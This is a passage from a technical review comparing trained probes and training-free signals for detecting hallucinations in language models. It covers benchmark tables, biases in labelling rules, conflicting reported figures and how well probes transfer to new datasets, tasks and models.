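DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers, but only 0.62 when Llama wrote its own. Llama wrote both the true and the fabricated answers in the second test, so ChatGPT's style was no longer a clue. Losing that clue may not explain the whole drop, because the new answers also needed new labels and probably contained different kinds of error. SAPLMA's accuracy also fell when Azaria and Mitchell moved from constructed sentences to ones the model had written.

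### Strong results on one dataset and none on another

Hussain and Kantarcioglu base their conclusions mainly on RAGTruth and HaluBench, two datasets they describe as freely generated. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | Trained on labels | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | no | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | no | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
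| SelfCheckGPT | no | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| INSIDE | no | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on log-probabilities | yes | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | yes | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Word overlap | uses the reference | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

On HaluBench, the trained probes SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.88 over all twelve models, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. On RAGTruth, neither probe did better than guessing. DRIFT's comparison of layers doesn't seem to matter, because a version that simply joined the hidden states from the same upper layers did equally well.

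The classifier on log-probabilities helps to separate the effect of labels from the effect of access to hidden states. It is a logistic regression on a few statistics of the answer's token probabilities, such as their mean, minimum and slope. On HaluBench, training on labels raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.76, and DRIFT, which uses hidden states as well as labels, raised it to 0.91. Both seem to help, but the comparison isn't quite fair, since the classifier had a handful of inputs and DRIFT had nearly 50,000.

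However, HaluBench's true and fabricated answers may differ in some simple way. Word overlap alone reached an AUROC of 0.77, and DRIFT came close to its best score with only 20 labelled answers. HalluShift, which only measures how much the hidden state changes direction between two layers, scored 0.31, which would become 0.69 if its scores were reversed. When such crude measures separate the two groups, a trained probe may reach 0.91 partly by learning a feature of the dataset that has little to do with truth.

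### Conflicting numbers in *PARALLAX*

The paper gives different values for several of its main results.

| Result | One value | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap on HaluBench | about 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Highest score on RAGTruth | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Lowest score on RAGTruth | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91, 0.64 |
| DRIFT on the medical questions | 0.55 | 0.89, 0.40 |
| DRIFT on HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.80 |

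The conflict between the two values for word overlap on HaluBench is serious. The dataset is called free of shortcuts because the value is about 0.50, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu use 0.77 to calculate DRIFT's lead over the control.

The 0.78 on RAGTruth came from a trained method that measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. If that score is correct, RAGTruth is not the unsolved benchmark the paper describes. But the paper also says that all generation used greedy decoding, which would make the ten samples essentially identical and leave no variation to measure. Identical samples would also explain why INSIDE scored exactly 0.50 on four datasets and why SelfCheckGPT did poorly. Either the description or some of the results must be wrong, so the study is weak evidence against sampling-based methods.

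Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on all six. The diagonal shows the results for testing on the same dataset used for training.

| Trained on | HaluEval | Medical | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | **0.64** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Medical | 0.49 | **0.40** | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.52 | **0.60** | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
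| Legal | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.48** | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| RAGTruth | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | **0.44** | 0.31 |
| HaluBench | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | **0.80** |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that probes transfer well between datasets of the same kind but not between supplied and freely generated answers. Their example of good transfer is the score of 0.73 from HaluEval to HaluBench, but they class these datasets as different kinds. The probes more likely transferred because the datasets overlap or were built in similar ways.

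Three probes scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on HaluBench, so they usually ranked true answers as more suspicious than fabricated ones. This again suggests that some simple feature separates HaluBench's true and fabricated answers, because such a feature can move the score far from 0.5 even if the probe has learned nothing about truth. The table is weak evidence about transfer in general because its diagonal differs so much from the main results.

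### Who wrote the answers?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth and HaluBench as datasets in which the model answers freely, but the twelve models they tested almost certainly did not write the answers. Both datasets date from 2024 and came with labels, made by human experts for RAGTruth and by an automatic judge for HaluBench. Several of the tested models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B, came out later, so the labels can't apply to their answers. They also obtained hidden states by running each model over a prompt and a given response.

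The hidden states and token probabilities therefore reflect how Llama processes another model's text, which is also the problem with the HalluEntity biographies. SelfCheckGPT has a similar problem because it compares Llama's samples with an answer that Llama did not write.

Li and colleagues had each model in OpenHalDet write new answers to RAGTruth's prompts, and the results were much better:

| Study and model | Token probabilities | SAPLMA |
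|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Authorship would explain why token probabilities improved along with SAPLMA. SAPLMA's lead over perplexity in the new answers is only 0.03 to 0.08.

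But authorship probably isn't the whole explanation. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked almost as well on other models' answers, and the outside readers in *Grounding Probes* did well on a task much like RAGTruth's. The two RAGTruth studies also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o-mini instead of from human experts, and averaged the hidden states over the answer instead of using only the last token's.

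Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested on only 100 RAGTruth answers, a fifth of the 500 they used. On so few answers, a detector that guesses at random could easily score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62. This makes the ranking of methods on RAGTruth unreliable, though it can't explain a gap as large as the one between 0.46 and 0.78.

### Labels based on word overlap

Another difficulty is that answers the model writes itself have to be labeled. Many studies of short questions label them automatically with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is the share of the answer's words in that sequence, and recall is the share of the reference's words. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

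Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "The capital of France is Paris". Recall is 1 but precision is only 1/6, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\frac{1}{6}\times1}{\frac{1}{6}+1}=0.29$$

With a common threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as fabricated. If the reference is "born in 1950", the wrong answer "born in 1960" has an F1 of 0.67 and counts as true.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this rule with GPT-4o-mini's judgments of whether each answer was correct. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three sets of questions.

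| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap | Llama-3.1-8B, judge | Mistral-7B, word overlap | Mistral-7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Of these three scores, EigenScore is the best for both models with word-overlap labels, and semantic entropy is the best with the judge's labels. The answers and scores are the same in both cases, so the change in which score is best comes only from the labelling rule.

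The largest change was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to real Google searches, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower number, but the drop is 31% of the original AUROC. It may be more useful to say that perplexity lost about three quarters of its lead over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

People also checked 200 of Mistral's answers for the paper. They found that only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as fabricated were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. Word overlap fails less often than this in general, because the sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed. The experiment covered only training-free detectors, so it doesn't show how much word-overlap labels help or hurt trained heads.

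### Length as a shared bias

A bad labelling rule doesn't necessarily favour any detector. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish random labelling errors from errors that are related to the detector's score. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers labelled fabricated are really true, and a share $b$ of those labelled true are really fabricated. If these errors are random, then

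$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}-0.5=(1-a-b)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{real}}-0.5)$$

With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, a real AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.745 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.64. Both move closer to 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher.

This no longer holds when the label and the detector share a bias. Sequence probability and ROUGE-L, for example, both penalise long answers. If an answer is long and correct, the ROUGE-L rule wrongly labels it as fabricated and sequence probability flags it. The test counts that flag as a success, which gives sequence probability an advantage over detectors without this bias.

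Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods with seven labelling rules, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the methods depended on the labelling rule, which greatly changed how sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes performed relative to one another. Scores based only on the answer's length were competitive when labels came from word overlap or the similarity of sentence vectors, but came last when a language model judged the answers. On 450 answers also labelled by people, the language model judges agreed with the human labels better than the other rules did.

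This casts doubt on some results that favour sequence probability. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used word-overlap labels, so at least part of sequence probability's lead over its length-normalised version could come from the shared length bias. A head trained on word-overlap labels can also learn that long answers tend to be labelled as fabricated.

*The Illusion of Progress* found that answer length remained useful even when a judge labeled the answers. When the models saw five example answers first, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy scored 0.773 and 0.732, and perplexity scored 0.784 and 0.635. Length ranked last in the comparison by Santilli and colleagues. The difference may be due to the models, the prompts or the use of several samples.

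If wrong answers are longer, length is a legitimate clue to error. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that a model may add detail to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake can lead to others. But the clue should disappear if the prompt sets the length of the answer. A link between length and error would also make length a useful baseline for other signals. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so a word count may give much of the same information.

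### A judge can use the wrong standard

Both papers recommend language models as judges, but this only works if the judge applies the right standard. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards for short questions. A judge of faithfulness counts an answer as fabricated if it contains anything the reference doesn't support. A judge of factual correctness does so only if the answer contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer correctly adds that the city is on the Seine, only the faithfulness judge counts the answer as fabricated.

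One person labelled 900 answers from three models for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of these, and the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table compares automatic labels with the first person's, and each range covers the three models.

| Source of labels | Kappa |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold tuned on human labels | 0.35 to 0.47 |
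| Inference model, strict entailment | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt about faithfulness | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt about factual correctness | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt about faithfulness | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt about factual correctness | 0.71 to 0.76 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral-7B. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the prompt, so strong judges may differ in whether they apply the intended standard. The best ROUGE-L thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 that most studies use.

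When Valjakka and colleagues also removed the extra details from some answers and labelled them again with a faithfulness prompt, the share of correct answers that the judge rejected fell from 53% to 23%. Longer answers usually contain more details, so a judge with this prompt can bring back the length bias it was meant to remove. The semantic entropy results in *Nature* may be affected too, because Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each sentence meant the same as the expected answer, which Valjakka and colleagues class as a test of faithfulness.

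### The same baseline with very different scores

The lead of a trained head also depends on how a study scores the baseline. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained probes on the entity labels that Obeso and colleagues released, but report much worse results for token entropy:

| Dataset | Liang and Wang | Obeso and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Obeso and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B |
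|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

On LongFact, Liang and Wang's linear probe scored 0.90, which was 0.39 higher than entropy. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe beat entropy by 0.11 to 0.15. Someone who read only Liang and Wang's paper, the newer of the two, would conclude that entropy is useless for long answers.

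The most likely reason is that the papers score different units. Obeso and colleagues give each entity the score of its highest-scoring token, while Liang and Wang score individual tokens. Suppose the three tokens of a fabricated name have entropies of 2.0, 0.1 and 0.05, and those of a true name have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.15. If each name is scored by its highest entropy, the fabricated name ranks above the true one, and the AUROC is 1. If each token is scored separately, the fabricated token has the higher entropy in only three of the nine pairs of a fabricated and a true token, so the AUROC falls to 0.33.

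Entropy is concentrated at the start of a name, where the model chooses which name to write, but a probe can be trained to flag every token in a fabricated name. Scoring by token therefore lowers entropy's score for a reason that would hardly matter to someone who wants to know which names to check.

Liang and Wang trained their probes on Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama-3.1-8B generated the HealthBench and TriviaQA answers. If they also used Qwen's probabilities for the baselines, the entropy on those two datasets measures Qwen's uncertainty about Llama's text. This mismatch can't explain the LongFact result, because Qwen generated those answers.

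Their results also contain an error. Each probe's accuracy equals its AUROC to four decimal places on all four datasets. Accuracy and AUROC are different quantities, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

### Why scores from different benchmarks can't be ranked together

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov treat a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together. They write the score of detector $d$ on benchmark $B$ as

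$$S(d;B)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the benchmark's label, $\hat{\ell}$ is the detector's output converted to the same form, and $\mu_B$ is the measure of agreement. The average covers the benchmark's mix of questions, answers and evidence. Two scores are directly comparable only if all of these are similar enough.

For example, DRIFT scored 0.91 on HaluBench and Obeso and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.87 on LongFact, but the tests are too different to show which is the better detector. DRIFT rated whole answers that its own model had not written, with labels from an automatic judge. The linear probe rated individual entities in long answers that its own model had written, with labels based on web searches.

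The conversion step can change a detector's score even when its output stays the same. In one of Belikova and Rykov's examples, a detector highlights part of a sentence as fabricated. Its score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence, and on the measure used for that unit.

They also studied 154 English texts in which several people had highlighted the fabricated parts. They scored one person's highlights, as if they were a detector's output, against a reference built from everyone else's. On an F1 measure that requires identical boundaries, people scored only 0.29 when the reference contained the characters that most of the others had marked, and 0.07 when it contained every character that anyone else had marked.

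Belikova and Rykov propose a more lenient measure that accepts any highlight lying entirely inside a marked passage. On this measure, the same people scored 0.41 and 0.75, so the wider reference now raised the score instead of lowering it. But a detector that highlights a single character inside each marked passage also gets a perfect score.

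## Do trained heads keep working on new subjects, tasks and models?

A trained head learns whatever separates the true examples in its training data from the false ones. That may be a sign of fabrication, or it may be a feature found only in that dataset, such as a style of writing. Token entropy and semantic entropy aren't trained on examples, so they can't pick up such a feature. Belikova and Rykov write that more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on familiar data but harder to transfer to other models, subjects and definitions of error.

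### Negated statements

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), an early challenge to trained heads from philosophy, rebuilt SAPLMA for LLaMA-30B. The paper tested each classifier on a topic missing from its training data, and accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, which looked like good transfer. It then negated some of the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. The table shows accuracy at three of the model's 60 layers.

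| Statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Negated science facts | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| The same, with more training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Companies | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Negated statements about companies | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| The same, with more training | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Five of the six classifiers without extra training did worse than that. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original, which would give an accuracy of about 0.18 on the science facts. The classifiers were therefore somewhat sensitive to negation, but not nearly enough. Extra training raised accuracy to only 0.53 to 0.63, even though it included the original version of every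 test statement and negated statements about the other topic.

Adding more negations to the training data might fix this failure. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the general problem would remain, because training needs statements whose labels nobody disputes. For nearly all such statements, "true" gives the same label as "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". A head that learned one of these properties instead of truth would still do well in tests, but it would fail on the obscure or disputed claims that people most need to check.

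Learning without labels doesn't solve the problem. They also trained contrast-consistent search on pairs of a statement and its negation, and its accuracy was 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At two of the three layers the probe had simply learned which sentence contained the negation. In the last layer, for example, it gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. This satisfies the method's loss almost perfectly, because the two probabilities are far apart and add up to about 1. The same is true of many other properties. For any property $P$ of a statement $x$,

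$$\Pr(x\wedge P)+\Pr(\neg x\vee\neg P)=1$$

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" is as consistent as a probe for "true".

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute failed transfer to the language models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Transfer failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, worked on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so this shows only that the larger model's probes did better than guessing. As a control, they trained probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These scored 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the real model, so the probes detect something that the model learned. Bao and colleagues acknowledge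 that what the probes detect may be a mixture of fact and widely accepted belief.

Their most practical test applied a probe trained on simple statements to answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote to TriviaQA questions. About 55% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were right. These figures mean it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. The probe did transfer to a new format, but the test didn't compare it with token probabilities, so it is hard to say whether it was worth training.

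Newer probes have similar weaknesses. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight published probes on answers that three models gave while playing someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same role. Playing a role is different from fabricating a date by mistake, but the result suggests that these probes had learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, though not in role-play.

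### Where in the answer the signal lies

A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong token. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes at every position in free-form answers by Mistral and Llama 3 models. They found a strong signal just after the question, before the model had written anything. The signal weakened as the answer went on, peaked at the tokens of the exact answer, and partly recovered at the end. The exact answer is the part that makes the response right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

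The table shows AUROCs for two instruction-tuned models. The first two rows use the answer's lowest logit (a token's raw score before the model converts it to a probability).

| Score | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit, whole answer | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
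| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe and the training-free score improved by about the same amount when they used the tokens of the exact answer. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the logits of the exact answer outperformed a probe on the last token, so the choice of token can determine which approach looks better.

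Finding the exact answer in a long response is difficult. For open questions, Orgad and colleagues searched the response for the reference answer and, if it wasn't there, had a language model extract the answer. Right answers were therefore often located by the search and wrong ones by the language model. If the two methods tend to mark slightly different tokens, a probe could learn that difference, although the training-free score improved too.

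### Transfer between ten tasks

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. The datasets covered trivia, film roles, mathematics, common-sense reasoning, gender bias, the sentiment of film reviews and questions about supplied documents. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, which is better than chance. Other researchers had taken results like this as evidence that models have a single internal signal for truth.

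Orgad and colleagues doubt that trained probes keep working on new tasks, because the probes rarely did better on an unfamiliar dataset than the lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens, which needs no training. Even this comparison favored the probes, because they counted an AUROC of 0.3 on a new dataset as 0.7, reasoning that the probe had learned a real signal that pointed the other way. A developer without labels for the new task would not know to reverse the scores.

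The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred fairly well between datasets that test factual recall, and between datasets that test common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill. Another possible explanation is that similar datasets share superficial features, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

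The same paper contains one of the strongest results for probes used on familiar data. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one that a probe trained on that task rated most likely to be right. Accuracy rose sharply on TriviaQA questions where Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the same wrong answer in at least half of the samples and the right answer in only a few. Across the harder groups of questions, the gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The probe hardly helped on questions that the model usually got right.

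The model often fails on the questions in these groups, so its usual answers are easy to improve on. Gekhman and colleagues found a much smaller gain over a whole set of questions. Still, the result shows that a probe can select a right answer that the model rarely gives, which a majority vote among the samples can't do.

Another set of probes predicted how the model would answer if resampled. Their AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for detecting questions that would draw more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for detecting questions to which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

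### A lead that reverses on TriviaQA

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on 1,260 labelled examples from HaluEval and tested them on other HaluEval examples and on TriviaQA. A trained head did much better than entropy on HaluEval but worse on TriviaQA. All figures are AUROCs for Gemma-2-9B.

| Detector | Trained on HaluEval labels | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
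| Length-normalised entropy | no | 0.549 | 0.709 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.628 | 0.719 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| HaloScope | yes | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| HalluSAE | yes | 0.929 | 0.804 |

SAPLMA, a plain linear probe in this study, led length-normalised entropy by 0.24 on HaluEval and trailed it by 0.07 on TriviaQA. Only about half of this swing came from SAPLMA getting worse. The rest came from entropy's score rising by 0.16, though it was calculated the same way on both datasets. The TriviaQA answers averaged 1.5 words, which leaves little room for uncertainty about wording. The comparison doesn't include a probe trained on TriviaQA, which would have shown how much SAPLMA lost by being trained on a different dataset.

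Training on HaluEval did not always lead to poor transfer, since HaloScope and HalluSAE both beat entropy on TriviaQA. HalluSAE uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. Here about 30 of 131,072 features are active at a time. Each feature $i$ gets a score for how strongly it favours a wrong answer over the right one:

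$$C_i=s_i\,\mathbf{w}_i^\top(\mathbf{u}_{\text{wrong}}-\mathbf{u}_{\text{right}})$$

Here $s_i$ is the feature's strength, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the vector it contributes to the hidden state, and $\mathbf{u}_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\mathbf{u}_{\text{right}}$ are the vectors the model uses to calculate the logits of the wrong and right answers. HalluSAE keeps the 100 highest-scoring features and trains a logistic regression on them.

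Chen and colleagues credit these features for HalluSAE's better transfer. The evidence for this is weak, because HaloScope uses ordinary hidden states and scored only 0.015 lower on TriviaQA. The paper also reports HalluSAE's TriviaQA score inconsistently, giving it as 0.840 in one place, and the discrepancy is larger than that gap. Some of the features also look specific to the training data. One marks answers that wrongly give the year 1993, which is unlikely to help much on other data.

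### Training on many datasets

If a head trained on one dataset learns that dataset's peculiarities, training on many might teach it something more general. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins by confirming the problem with Llama-2-7B-chat. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA classified 82% of new TruthfulQA examples correctly but only 54% of examples from eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

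They then trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the same eight, which cover three kinds of task absent from the training data: short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The last column gives results for probes also trained on examples from the test datasets.

| Method | Other tasks only | Test datasets included |
|---|---|---|
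| Probability of the answer | 60.9 | 67.5 |
| Asking the model | 64.8 | 68.7 |
| Logistic regression probe | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| Mean-difference probe | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7 | 85.2 |

The mean-difference probe subtracts the average hidden vector of the false examples from that of the true ones and uses the result as its weights:

$$\mathbf{w}=\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{true}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{false}}$$

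It can't adjust its weights to fit individual examples, which probably explains why it lost only one point on unfamiliar tasks while logistic regression lost ten.

The answer's probability also became almost seven points less accurate, even though it involves no trained head. It needs a threshold to classify answers as true or false, and Liu and colleagues used other tasks to choose that threshold and some example answers for the prompt. So a training-free signal can also lose accuracy in a new setting once a developer has to decide which answers to flag. AUROC doesn't reflect this loss because it doesn't require a threshold.

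Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added more kinds of task, but ten labelled examples from each of the 41 datasets, or 410 in total, worked about as well as 800 from each. On Mistral-7B, the mean-difference probe scored 77.1%, compared with 64.3% for the probability of the answer. On Llama-2-13B-chat, however, the probe was only about one point better than asking the model.

The models being tested did not write these answers, which weakens the evidence. GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for several datasets, including TriviaQA, one of the test sets. A probe could learn GPT-4-turbo's style from the training datasets and recognise it in the test, and adding more datasets with false answers written by GPT-4-turbo wouldn't prevent this. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the probes also did well on Story Cloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story, where the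 wrong endings come from the dataset. The mean-difference probe scored 73.1% there, compared with 57.0% for a signal based on the ending's probability, although choosing a wrong ending is not the same as fabricating.

### Learning to combine a few scores

Giving a detector very few inputs also limits what it can memorise, as Bouchard and Chauhan did with their weighted average of uncertainty scores. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) tested how many labels such combinations need and how well they transfer. They compared the weighted average with three other classifiers, sampling ten extra answers to each question. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine datasets covering mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, programming and long answers.

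The simpler combinations needed few labels. A weighted average usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers, and logistic regression after 200 to 300. The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, but the gains were modest, averaging about 0.03 in AUROC over the 20 settings with short answers. Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single score using the test answers, which gave it an advantage a developer would not have. The combinations had some of the same advantage, because the reported results are for the best of four ways of combining scores.

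To test transfer, they trained on one dataset and tested on a related one, for example from claims about rivers to claims about edible mushrooms. The combination still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, tied in two and lost in three. The losses were small:

| Model and test | Combination trained on a related dataset | Best single score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BigMath | 0.85 | 0.86 |
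| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Moving to the related dataset never lowered performance by more than 0.03. Most probes transfer much worse, but these moves were also much easier. Chauhan and colleagues did not train on mathematics and test on factual questions, or train on GPT-4o's answers and test on Gemini's, and they warn that such moves could lower performance much more.

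Training also helps less when all the inputs measure the same thing. Combinations of token-probability scores beat the best of those scores in only 11 of 20 settings, compared with 19 of 20 for combinations based on the text of the samples. The mean, minimum and entropy of one set of probabilities tend to rise and fall together, so a classifier gains little from combining them. The larger gains from sampled text require generating ten extra answers.

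### Which changes matter most?

The results for SAPLMA and UHead suggest that a new subject hurts trained heads' performance the least, provided the task and format stay the same. Obeso and colleagues found that answer length matters more, especially when a probe trained on short answers has to judge long ones.

A change of task poses the greatest risk to trained heads. When the task changed, Orgad and colleagues' probes and Vazhentsev and colleagues' attention-based detectors mostly lost their lead over training-free scores. Both groups trained on a narrow range of tasks, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a wider range would have helped.

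The evidence on whether trained heads work across languages is mixed. UHead trained on English biographies worked in Russian, Chinese and German. *Gaokerena* describes a team that adapted UHead to Persian medical text, first by translating its English training data. Translation changed the meaning of some claims, and matching the translated claims to the right tokens introduced more errors because one English token can become several Persian ones. The team then decided to start again with new data.

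They instead had two Persian medical models answer 1,600 questions in Persian. Another language model labelled over 54,000 claims from each model's answers, about 18% of them as false. They then trained a separate head for each model, even though both models come from the same base model, Aya-Expanse-8B. This shows that developers can rebuild UHead for a new language with manageable effort. The team did not report trying an English head, so the study doesn't show that one would have failed in Persian.

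Changing the language model affects both approaches. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to judge whether statements were true, then reused the probes they had trained on the original model. The probes' accuracy rose by four to six points, so a head can keep working after some changes to its model. But fine-tuning for a purpose other than judging truth might make the probes less accurate.

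Fine-tuning can also disrupt a training-free signal. In *Gaokerena*, extra training on Persian medical text raised Aya-Expanse's score on a medical exam from 34.5% to 38.7%, but the number of questions on which it chose the same option in all five attempts fell from 44 to 10 of the 168. A disagreement threshold set on the original model would flag many more answers from the fine-tuned model, even though the latter is more accurate.

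The usefulness of token probabilities varies even more between model families. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Chauhan and colleagues found that the best score based on the token probabilities of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores based on comparing samples stayed between 0.78 and 0.85 for all four models tested. A developer who relied on token probabilities and switched from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro would lose almost all of the signal on these questions, and would need some labelled answers to discover this.

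## Can either approach catch confident errors?

When a model guesses a birthday, its probabilities are spread out, its answer changes from one attempt to the next, and its hidden states lack some of the usual signs of recall. Trained heads and training-free signals can both detect these signs of missing knowledge. But a model can also give a false answer because of something it has learned, and both approaches will miss such errors if they only detect whether the model is recalling something.

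Cheang and colleagues defend this position with the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. A model may answer "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because the city and his name often appear together in training text, and they say it goes through the same stages as when it recalls a fact correctly. Their example of a true sentence produced in this way, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also false, since he taught law there but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

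### Sorting errors by their dependence on the name

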